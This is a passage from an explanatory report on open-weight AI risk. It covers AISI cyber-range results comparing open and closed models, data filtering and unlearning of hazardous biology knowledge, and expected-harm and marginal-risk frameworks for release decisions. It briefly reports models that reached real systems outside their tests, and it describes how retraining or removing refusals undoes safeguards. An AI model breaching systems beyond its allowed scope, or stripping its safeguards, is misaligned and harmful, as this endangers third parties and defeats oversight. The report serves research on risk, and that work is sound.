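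The score also depends on how much computing the testers allow. They usually set a limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the limit added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. An attacker who uses more computing than the testers allowed might therefore get further.

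### How far open models were behind in July 2026

To measure the lag, the institute finds an earlier closed model that performs about as well as the open one and counts the months between their releases. For example, GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
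|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

UK AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which kept up on the short tasks but not on the simulated network. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months old when V4-Pro came out, and was not one of the strongest closed models even when new.

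The institute has fewer ranges than short tasks, so it treats the ranges as weaker evidence about the lag. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, perhaps because it lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going. The institute made no special effort at elicitation, so it probably underestimated the open models slightly.

The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, these are prices per attempt, and V4-Pro made less progress for the money. A fairer comparison uses short tasks that both models in each pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as V4-Pro.

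### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Later in July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They report that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

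Kimi K3 was further behind on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model has to turn a known flaw in browser software into a working attack. It scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The leading models achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker hijack the target, on an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any.

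Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. The institute used three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. The table shows how often each model completed the attack, using figures from Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

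| Range | What the model faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | A small company with basic protections; the model starts inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Tighter security; the model starts outside, without a login | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A well-secured company with no deliberate way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With so few attempts, the test could have missed a modest difference between the two models. The institute had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it. Kimi refused nothing, so an attacker would not have had to remove its refusal training.

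*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful Kimi run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, the total cost per success was about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. The true figures may be higher, because an agent that never finishes can use up its whole token budget.

OpenAI's newest models are well ahead of Kimi, which never completed the hardest range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models completed it in every finished run, with their safeguards off. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168, four times the cost of a successful Kimi run on other ranges. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026)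 notes that a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result may somewhat overstate its ability.

The institute concludes that the lag between open and closed models has broadly held, since Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. The lag would be a little longer if it were counted to the publication of Kimi's weights, or if Kimi were compared with Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks, and ten attempts per range might not have been enough to detect the difference.

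### What a few months means for defenders

The lag gives defenders some warning. If a closed model can do something today, people will probably be able to download a model with the same ability within months, without the safeguards on the developer's servers. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so if the lag stays at four to seven months, an open model that can complete Zero Energy will arrive between about March and June 2027. The NCSC also expects open models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

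In the meantime, defenders can use the closed models to find and fix flaws. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Following this advice is much harder for a hospital with old equipment than for a software company.

Defenders also can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as the NCSC's Dave Chismon argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker may not care if an agent crashes a machine, but a hospital can't take that risk with its own systems. Some defenders may not have access to the best models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. An order like that takes away much of the warning's benefit for defenders in other countries.

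A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that open models are closer to closed ones in ability, because all the models are improving faster. The institute also tracks the length of task that the best models can complete with 80% reliability. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the estimated doubling time for this length fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The gap in task length is then roughly:

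gap = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If open models lagged closed models by 8 months (the middle of the 2025 range) and the length of tasks models could handle doubled every 8 months, closed models could handle tasks twice as long as open models could. With a lag of 5.5 months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, they could handle tasks about 2.25 times as long. This rough calculation suggests that defenders now have less time to prepare for a jump at least as large.

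### Why the lag doesn't measure harm

The lag measures models only against each other, so it would be the same whether both were harmless or both were devastating. The harm depends on what the models can do to real networks and how many people use them to do it.

The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones. The Last Ones has a built-in route for the attacker, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The newer ranges are more realistic. Doing Life has antivirus software on every machine, and the NCSC reviewed the design of Zero Energy. But nobody was defending any of these networks during the tests. A 15-hour run would give a security team plenty of time to notice an intruder, though many small organisations don't have a security team. RAND wants future tests to include active defenders, which would make the tests much more complicated and expensive.

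Some real systems are poorly protected too. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. Martin reports that the models mostly got in through basic means. Chismon's warning came after these incidents.

So far, attacks don't seem to have risen as fast as the models' abilities. Martin reported in both September and November 2026 that a rise in attacks comparable to the surge in newly found flaws had not yet appeared. By June, according to Epoch AI, sceptics had made a similar argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is only weak reassurance about open models, because GPT-5.5 is closed and has safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public only in November, too recently for these observations to reflect their effect.

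In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects attacks to increase. It predicts that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale, but will probably not change their goals. A gang with enough skilled people to attack ten companies a month might be able to attack a hundred by using AI agents, even if the agents were no better than its people.

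These results don't carry over to biology, and UK AISI warns against using them to draw conclusions about other abilities. An agent can retry a failed cyber attack within minutes, but someone repeating a failed biology experiment needs more materials and perhaps weeks of work. The lag may also be different in biology, since the best open models already roughly match GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's tests in that field.

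## Leaving hazardous knowledge out of an open model

Nobody can monitor how an open model is used or withdraw it after release, but its developer may be able to limit what it knows beforehand. Ideally, the model would teach students how viruses cause disease and help them with failing experiments, but lack the knowledge an attacker needs. Whether that is possible depends on how much of the knowledge students need is also useful to attackers.

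### Three approaches

| Approach | When it acts | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before training | Removes hazardous text so that the model never learns from it | Removes useful text too, and the model can still use hazardous text that a user supplies |
| Unlearning | After training | Changes the weights to suppress what the model has learned | Further training often brings the knowledge back |
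| Resistance to retraining | During or after training | Prepares the weights so that later training restores the knowledge more slowly | Makes recovery more expensive but doesn't prevent it |

Unlearning is attractive because a developer can apply it to a finished model. One common method scrambles the model's internal signals when the input concerns the hazardous subject, while leaving its processing of other text alone. But the knowledge seems to stay in the weights. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to shallow changes that suppress the knowledge without erasing it. According to *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), more training can restore the knowledge, even on unrelated text. A school that trained such a model on its own lessons might undo the safeguard by accident.

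Other researchers have tried to make the suppression last. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reports a method that withstood hundreds of steps of further training. Each step adjusts the model's weights after it reads one batch of text. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents a newer method, but warns that developers may rely too heavily on unlearning as a complete guarantee.

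### How data filtering works

The developer first decides what counts as hazardous. BioTIER's three sets of questions are a starting point, since it makes more sense to remove knowledge that nobody should get from a chatbot than knowledge that verified researchers need.

Next, software flags the documents that contain hazardous knowledge, since the training data may include hundreds of millions of documents, too many for experts to read. A first pass that takes little compute can search for technical terms, and a small language model can then classify the flagged documents in context. The developer has to choose how strict to make the filter, because a stricter one catches more hazardous text but also removes more useful text.

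The developer then trains the model on the remaining text, usually adding other text to replace what was removed. It tests the model on the hazardous subject and on general ability, and compares the results with those of an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data. Without that comparison, a low score on hazardous questions might only mean that the model is weak in general.

### Testing a filtered model

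In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) followed these steps with language models that had 6.9 billion weights. They used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions, as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Experts wrote the questions to be harmless in themselves but close to knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

The researchers compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms from papers on the same subjects. Their strict filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training data. In the last stage of training, a second version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and kept some of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

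O'Brien and colleagues dropped nearly a third of the WMDP-Bio questions from the multiple-choice test because three other models could pick the right answer without seeing the question. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the possible answers side by side. Random guessing would score about 25% on each of the first three tests in the table.

| Test | No filter | Strict filter | More lenient filter |
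|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Filtering roughly halved the model's advantage over guessing on the first test and removed nearly all of it on the second, while the model's general ability hardly changed. Some of the remaining advantage on the first test may have come from clues in the answer options.

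The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on relevant scientific papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models whose only safeguards were added after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly weakened one of those later safeguards but did not weaken the filtered models' resistance. O'Brien and colleagues did not test Tamirisa and colleagues' method, partly because other researchers had found that it resisted retraining poorly and damaged the model's other abilities.

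Even 10,000 steps is a small obstacle. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing this filter would take less than $100 of computing if suitable text were ready to use. O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing is a weak barrier but think collecting good text could be a stronger one, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That sum also covered other subjects and writing the questions, so the biology texts alone probably cost much less.

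The filtered models could also use hazardous information that somebody gave them. The researchers had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions that a non-expert should find easy with the summary of a scientific paper but hard without it. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, largely prevented this and worked best when combined with filtering. But no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried.

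O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the right text could also read it without a model. That limits the uplift if all the person needs is a fact. But finding information is only one of the five kinds of help a model can give. A novice with the right paper may not understand it, and a filtered model could still explain it.

Teaching the models false biology didn't solve the problem either. It added little protection beyond filtering and often raised their scores on the hazardous questions. It could also lead a model used as a tutor to teach students false biology.

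### Whether it works in larger models

No public study appears to have repeated this experiment with a larger language model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many weights as the models in the experiment. The main studies from 2026 used smaller models, but they compared several sizes and so offer some evidence of a trend.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their best filter removed individual medical words and phrases rather than whole documents. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.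 Both filters had more effect on larger models.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion weights. Filtering set larger models further back on the excluded subjects, which included cyber security and nuclear physics, but not on other subjects. They suggest that a small model's performance on any subject comes mostly from its general command of language, while a larger model learns more that is specific to the subject and so loses more when that subject is filtered out.

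That is encouraging, but these trends come mostly from measurements of how well models predict text. Larger models also reason better, and might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of the gpt-oss models' training data, yet the version it altered for its worst-case test did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's biology tests. This is weak evidence that models can fill in what was filtered out, because that version had extra training in biology and there was no unfiltered version for comparison.

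A filter also has to find most of the relevant text. When Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabelled, the filtered models learned the excluded subjects about as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training. A real filter should miss less than that, but it would have to handle many languages and catch hazardous passages in otherwise harmless documents.

Developers can add a second layer of protection during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered data but periodically interrupted the training to make them worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. In a model with about a billion weights, undoing this took 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone, but that was still only 2.1 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the amount used in the original training. The models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood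 much more retraining, but the results aren't directly comparable because Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models and measured how well they predicted medical text, not whether they could answer exam questions.

It is hard to tell how much of this research developers have applied to the models that people download. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, describes filters for personal data and sexual content and says filters for individual harms will come later. Beam had the highest score of the 13 open models on SecureBio's pathogen test.

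### Models trained on biological sequences

Hazardous knowledge seems easier to separate out in models that learn from DNA or proteins than in models that learn from ordinary text. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) describes two open models as examples. The developers of Evo 2, which learns patterns in DNA, left viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data. The developers of ESM3-open, which works with proteins, left out sequences unique to viruses.

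Maiwald and colleagues tested such exclusions by training protein models of several sizes with and without viral data. The models trained without it did worse on viral proteins, especially the larger models, but almost as well on other proteins. When the researchers excluded only some families of virus, performance fell mostly on those families. Evidently, much of a model's ability to handle a viral family comes from that family's own sequences, so a developer can exclude one family without greatly reducing performance on the others.

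Researchers have since partly recovered the excluded abilities in models of this kind. Leaving out knowledge about viruses may also make a model less useful for designing vaccines, as Black and colleagues point out.

Ordinary text doesn't divide neatly into hazardous and harmless knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) observes that the two share vocabulary, concepts and explanations of cause and effect. For example, the same textbook explanation of how infections spread could help a student or an attacker.

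### Facts, reasoning and planning

A developer can remove a narrow fact from a model's training data with little effort or loss if it appears in only a few documents and has few other uses. Reasoning is harder to remove because the same skill applies to many subjects. To explain why a weather station reads 45°C on a mild day, a model has to rank the possible causes and suggest a test for each. Diagnosing a failed cell culture takes the same kind of reasoning with different facts. A model can learn it from car repair manuals, programming forums and medical case reports, and removing all of those would ruin the model as a tutor. Planning is just as general, since recipes and building projects also teach a model to put steps in order.

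The *Deep Ignorance* results mostly fit this argument. Filtering removed facts but left general ability intact, and the models could use the missing facts when someone supplied them. However, the tests used short factual questions and didn't include troubleshooting an experiment or planning a project, so they don't measure how much of those abilities survived.

Some evidence also suggests that general ability is of limited use without the facts. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still followed everyday instructions about as well as before, but their answers to common health questions were about ten times less likely to be correct. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A model that knew nothing about a particular virus might be just as bad at diagnosing problems in experiments with it. But these models were small, and a larger one might get further by reasoning.

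A filter's value depends on which facts an attacker lacks. *Bergson* (2026) reports an experiment that traced a model's performance on hazardous biology questions back to individual words in its training text. Leaving out the most influential 10% harmed that performance 21 times as much as leaving out a random 10%. This suggests that a precise filter could remove a lot of specialist knowledge while keeping most of the text. If an attack depends on a rare detail from that text, removing the detail could block a necessary step.

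But a novice's first obstacles may be much more ordinary. In Active Site's trial, the strongest sign that models helped was in cell culture, which biology students also have to learn. If most of the uplift comes from routine methods like this, a filter that leaves in what biology students need will do little to stop an attacker.

Filtering seems even less suited to preventing help with choosing victims or deceiving suppliers. Bengio and colleagues report that it works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts but not for tendencies such as using abusive language or agreeing to harmful requests. A model could learn how to deceive a supplier from novels, business advice and news reports about fraud, so there is no specialist literature to remove. Refusals and monitoring are better ways to prevent such help,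 but neither is dependable once the weights are public.

### What students would lose

Much of the harm from a broad filter would fall on students of medicine and public health. O'Brien and colleagues published random examples of what even their more lenient filter removed. The examples included a study of patients with hepatitis B, a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics, and an article about the deadliest viruses. The filter also removed a report on oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic and an article about a basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic.

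More accurate filtering software could keep the basketball document in the training data. In one test, the list of terms caught 98% of the documents it was meant to find, but 56% of what it flagged was harmless. Better software wouldn't settle whether to keep the hepatitis study, because the study may teach a model something about viruses that is useful to both a doctor and an attacker.

The usual tests can easily miss this loss. O'Brien and colleagues reported no apparent damage outside biology. Their test of harmless biology used school and college questions and left out virology because its questions overlapped too much with the hazardous ones. A filtered model could therefore do well on every test of general ability and still be a poor virology tutor.

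Glarou and Jaggi measured the damage to a neighbouring subject more directly. In their largest model, filtering out medicine raised the error on biology questions about a third as much as the error on medical questions, and hardly changed the error on other subjects. Adding suppression more than tripled the increase in medical error but made the increase in biology error only about a third larger, so the combination was more selective than filtering alone.

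A model with gaps may also give students false answers without warning. Rathi and Radford found that they could train a filtered model to decline medical questions instead. A model filtered by removing individual words learned to do this better than an unfiltered one, without refusing many more everyday requests. But the filtered models were worse at distinguishing branches of medicine, so a developer might struggle to make them decline questions about infectious disease while still answering those about neurology.

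*Mark, Don't Erase* reports that a model's refusals become more precise when it retains more knowledge of the hazardous subject. It proposes marking hazardous sentences during training instead of removing them, so that the model learns to recognise them. That might suit a closed model, but in an open one it would leave the knowledge in the weights and rely on refusals that users can remove.

A university could fill some of the gaps in a filtered model's knowledge by giving it the university's textbooks and lecture notes. The model's ability to use supplied text would help students, but it also weakens filtering as a safeguard because attackers can supply text too. However, attackers have to find the text first and judge whether it is reliable, while students get a reading list from a teacher.

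Developers could also keep each sensitive subject in a removable part of the model. Roland and colleagues built models this way and found that removing a part had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. Producing five versions of a model by filtering would take five training runs, but this method could do it in one. A developer could publish the weights without the virology part and offer the complete model to verified users through a hosted service. Roland and colleagues caution that heavily overlapping abilities may be impossible to separate by any method. Even if the separation worked, someone studying virology on their own, with no institution to vouch for them, would only have access to the version without the virology part.

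## From measured uplift to a decision about release

Whether a developer should publish a model's weights depends not only on how much the model helps novices, but also on how much harm that help would lead to, what people would lose without the model, and whether somebody else is about to publish a similar one.

### Expected harm

The usual way to turn uplift into a risk estimate is to multiply three quantities:

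expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from a success

Uplift studies help estimate only the middle term, and usually only part of it. Suppose an attack takes five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole attack then succeeds about 3% of the time. If a model raises each step's chance to 60%, the attack succeeds about 8% of the time, or two and a half times as often. A small trial of any one step could easily miss that ten-percentage-point improvement.

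Adding a sixth step with a 1% chance of success, which the model doesn't affect, limits the overall chance to 1%, even if the model makes the other five steps certain. Raising each of those five from 50% to 60% increases the overall chance from about 0.03% to 0.08%. That is still a factor of two and a half, so a ratio alone doesn't show whether the risk has become large.

The 1% limit also holds only if the attacker gets one try at the sixth step. Someone who could make 100 independent tries would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. The attacker may be able to repeat a failed experiment, though slowly, but approaching a suspicious supplier 100 times is more likely to lead to a police investigation.

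| Term | What uplift studies contribute | What they leave blank |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Nothing, because researchers assign the task | How many people would try, and what deters or encourages them |
| Chance of success | The effect of a model on the steps tested | Untested steps, getting supplies and avoiding detection |
| Damage | Very little | How far an epidemic would spread, and whether a model makes worse attacks possible |

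The first row could matter as much as the second. People may give up on an attack because it looks too hard, they expect to be caught, or they would need a helper who might report them. A model could weaken all of these deterrents. Monitoring can also deter people who would have escaped detection, since they don't know what the company can see. Running a private copy of an open model removes that deterrent.

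Suppose, again with invented numbers, that somebody attempts an attack once every ten years, 3% of attempts succeed, and a success kills 1,000 people. The expected harm is about three deaths a year. If a model raises the success rate to 8%, the expected harm rises to about eight deaths a year. If the model also leads 50% more people to try, it rises to about 12, but an uplift trial would not detect the increase from eight to 12.

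*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. If so, models may increase the number of attempted attacks more than their chances of success. This is probably truer of shootings and bombings than of biological attacks, which few recruits could attempt.

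The number of attempts can also change for reasons unrelated to any particular model. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more non-great-power conflicts would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, especially biological terrorism. A model that was safe enough to publish in a calm year might not be safe enough in a violent one, and the developer can't take the weights back once they are published.

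Filling in every term would still not make the result reliable. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) points out that analysts can't assign a probability to an event they haven't thought of, and that people tend to infer future risks only from past ones. It proposes systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios as part of estimating the risk. That should produce a longer list of possible attacks, though nobody can tell how many are still missing.

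The equation is therefore more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for producing a number of deaths.

### Many novices or a few specialists

Most biology trials recruit novices, and OpenAI's High threshold also refers to novices. Some people who work on biological risk think this focus is a mistake, because a trained person who lacks one piece of knowledge may be much more dangerous than a novice who lacks nearly everything. Others reply that there are far more novices than trained people.

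The invented figures below show what the disagreement depends on. They are based on a population of 100 million novices and 200,000 specialists, of whom one in ten million tries in a given year.

| Who gains | Attempts per year | Success without the model | Success with the model | Extra successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, a little | 10 | 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.0001 |
| Specialists, the missing piece | 0.02 | 1% | 10% | 0.0018 |
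| Novices, a lot | 10 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.0099 |

Doubling the novices' tiny chance of success adds almost nothing to the risk. Helping the specialists adds 18 times as much, although they make only one attempt every 50 years. But if a model could raise the novices' chance to one in a thousand, there are so many of them that they would add more risk than everything else. The main question is therefore whether a model can help novices that much. Active Site's trial gives little sign that the models of 2025 could, but it is one trial and those models are old.

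The assumption that everyone is equally likely to try also favours the novices. Righetti's estimates put biologists with a laboratory doctorate above everyone else, though the margins of error are wide enough that this order could be wrong.

History seems to support a focus on trained people. Aum Shinrikyo's lead scientist was a virologist, and the FBI concluded that a researcher at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. But these attacks happened when hardly anyone without training could get far, so they don't show who would try if a model made the work look possible.

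Another argument is that novice trials give a late warning. People who know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer should benefit from a better model before beginners do, so by the time novices succeed in a trial, specialists may have had the same help for a year or more. A developer that waits for novices to succeed could meanwhile publish several open models that help specialists, and it can't withdraw any of them. OpenAI's early GPT-4 trial, in which experts seemed to gain more than students, supports this argument only weakly.

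One reply is that specialists have less to gain. Some already have the knowledge and laboratory to do the dangerous work, so a model may save them time without changing whether they succeed. Another is that a novice trial needn't be late if researchers look at partial progress, as Active Site did.

Researchers can also get early evidence about open models by running the trial on a closed one. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, part of the agency's 2024 report, recommends treating the abilities of leading closed models as a warning sign, because open models are likely to match them within months or years. But the results may come too late to be useful. Active Site's novices finished their laboratory work in August 2025, and the results came out in 2026. If open models were only a few months behind, most of the warning time could have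 passed by then.

Specialists are harder to study than novices because they vary so much in skill. A virologist three years out of university and one with 20 years' experience are both experts, and in a small trial chance could easily put most of the better ones in the same group. A crossover design would help. Each specialist does one task with only the internet and a similar task with both the internet and the model, and researchers compare that person's two results. Half the specialists use the model on their first task and half on their second. This design requires pairs of equally hard tasks, and what people learn from the first task may help them with the second.

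Novices and specialists are also only the two ends of a range. Biology graduates far outnumber virologists and are much closer to success than complete beginners. Biology graduates who are good at using AI may be the most important people to study, but neither Active Site's novices nor Anthropic's biologists with doctorates quite represent them.

### Marginal risk

Total harm is so difficult to estimate that many people prefer to ask how much harm a release would add. In the framework Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024, analysts name a specific threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and then show how much risk open models add, which is called the marginal risk. They also consider how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and state their assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier studies, they found that the research at the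 time was too weak to establish the marginal risk of open models.

NTIA reports that when the US government asked for comments on open models that year, the idea already had general support from commenters, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The agency then defined marginal risk more narrowly. An open model has to pose more risk than a comparable closed model, than other technologies such as search engines or smaller AI models, and than the open models that people can already download.

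These conditions rule out some bad arguments. If people can already learn how a virus enters a cell from a textbook, a search engine and last year's open model, a new model's ability to explain it is no reason to keep that model closed.

Measured uplift depends heavily on the comparison. A current open model would probably help novices a great deal with written biology questions compared with the internet alone, but hardly at all compared with an open model from the month before. Both findings would be correct, but a developer that wants to publish its model will naturally prefer the second, as Reflection did when it compared Beam with Kimi K3.

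The main objection to judging each release only by the risk it adds is the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose a rule permits any release that adds less than one percentage point to novices' chance of success. Starting from 2%, ten releases could raise that chance to almost 12% without breaking the rule. If each added nearly a point, a fixed ceiling of 5% would have blocked the fourth release.

A defender of measuring marginal risk can reply that the small number is still the right one for deciding whether to release a model. If nine similar models are already public, withholding the tenth protects almost nobody and deprives everyone who would have used it for something good. On this view, people should have objected before the earlier releases. The argument is correct for a single release, but it makes each developer's decision depend on what the others have done. Two developers can each truthfully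 say that the other's model already poses the same risk, and then both publish a slightly more dangerous one.

NTIA warned against using marginal analysis to justify distributing an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist. A developer could report two comparisons, one with the latest open models to show what its own release adds, and one with a fixed starting point, such as the internet without AI, to show the combined effect of all releases so far. If only the second figure is alarming, withholding one model won't help much, but there is a strong reason to set a common ceiling or improve defences elsewhere.

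Once any developer publishes a model above a fixed ceiling, everyone else who obeys the ceiling gives up the benefits of a stronger model without making the world much safer. A fixed ceiling therefore needs either an agreement among developers or a law that covers most of them.

NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may appear only after its release. No choice of comparison solves this problem.

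The same reasoning applies to benefits. If an existing open model can already teach fractions, a class of ten-year-olds loses very little when a better one is withheld. A doctoral student, a hospital's security team or a university working in a neglected language might lose much more. Restricting only the most capable models would therefore have little effect on most beginners and would mainly affect advanced students and researchers.

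### When to publish

GitHub, a service where programmers share code, told NTIA in 2024 that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, wanted developers to remain free to publish the weights of even the most capable models. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar case in December, when it asked US lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

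These organisations want open release unless somebody shows added harm. They have commercial reasons, but their best argument doesn't depend on those. People already benefit from open models, while much of the predicted harm rests on long chains of estimates. Nobody can prove that a model will never help an attacker, so requiring such proof would keep every useful model closed. The people who would lose most include those whom closed services serve badly, such as people teaching themselves biology.

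The loss to learners is also easy to leave out of a risk estimate because each learner loses only a little. If a restriction made ten million learners lose one hour each, the total would be about 5,000 years of full-time study. Comparing that with a small chance of an epidemic is awkward, but leaving it out means counting it as zero.

The weakness of this position is that it puts the burden of proof on those who want to wait. If they are right, the proof may come from an attack with a model that nobody can withdraw. The argument was stronger for the open models of 2024, which were much less capable. The government largely agreed with it then, and Fortune (2024) quoted Alan Davidson of the Commerce Department as saying "We recognize the importance of open systems". But NTIA's advice was to keep watching, so it made no promise about later models.

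Others would base the release decision on what a model can do. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes tiers in which a model becomes more open as its developer demonstrates that it is safe. A developer could choose an option between a public download and a closed service, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers or releasing them to more people in stages. This approach is attractive because most models could stay fully open. Restrictions would apply to the few with dangerous abilities and would hardly affect a school that needs a mathematics tutor.

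The weak part of a tiered system, though, is the testing that determines the tiers. A developer that tests only the released version will put its model in too low a tier, and a tier based on trials with novices might not reflect how much the model helps specialists. *Beyond the Binary* also points out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. If developers grade their own models, the least careful developer determines what everyone can download.

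A stricter option is to delay release until defences have caught up. Z.ai did this on a small scale when it held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. The case for waiting is that a developer can still release a model later but can't recall it once it is out. Users can remove an open model's guardrails, so the defences have to exist outside the model and be ready before attackers get the model.

Delaying release makes more sense for cyber security than for biology, where it is much less clear when the delay would end. Better vaccines, air filtration and disease surveillance could take many years to develop, and a developer can't know when they are good enough. Students could use closed models in the meantime, but their questions wouldn't be private, and the safeguards might wrongly refuse some of them. A delay by one developer also does little if another publishes a similar model a month later.

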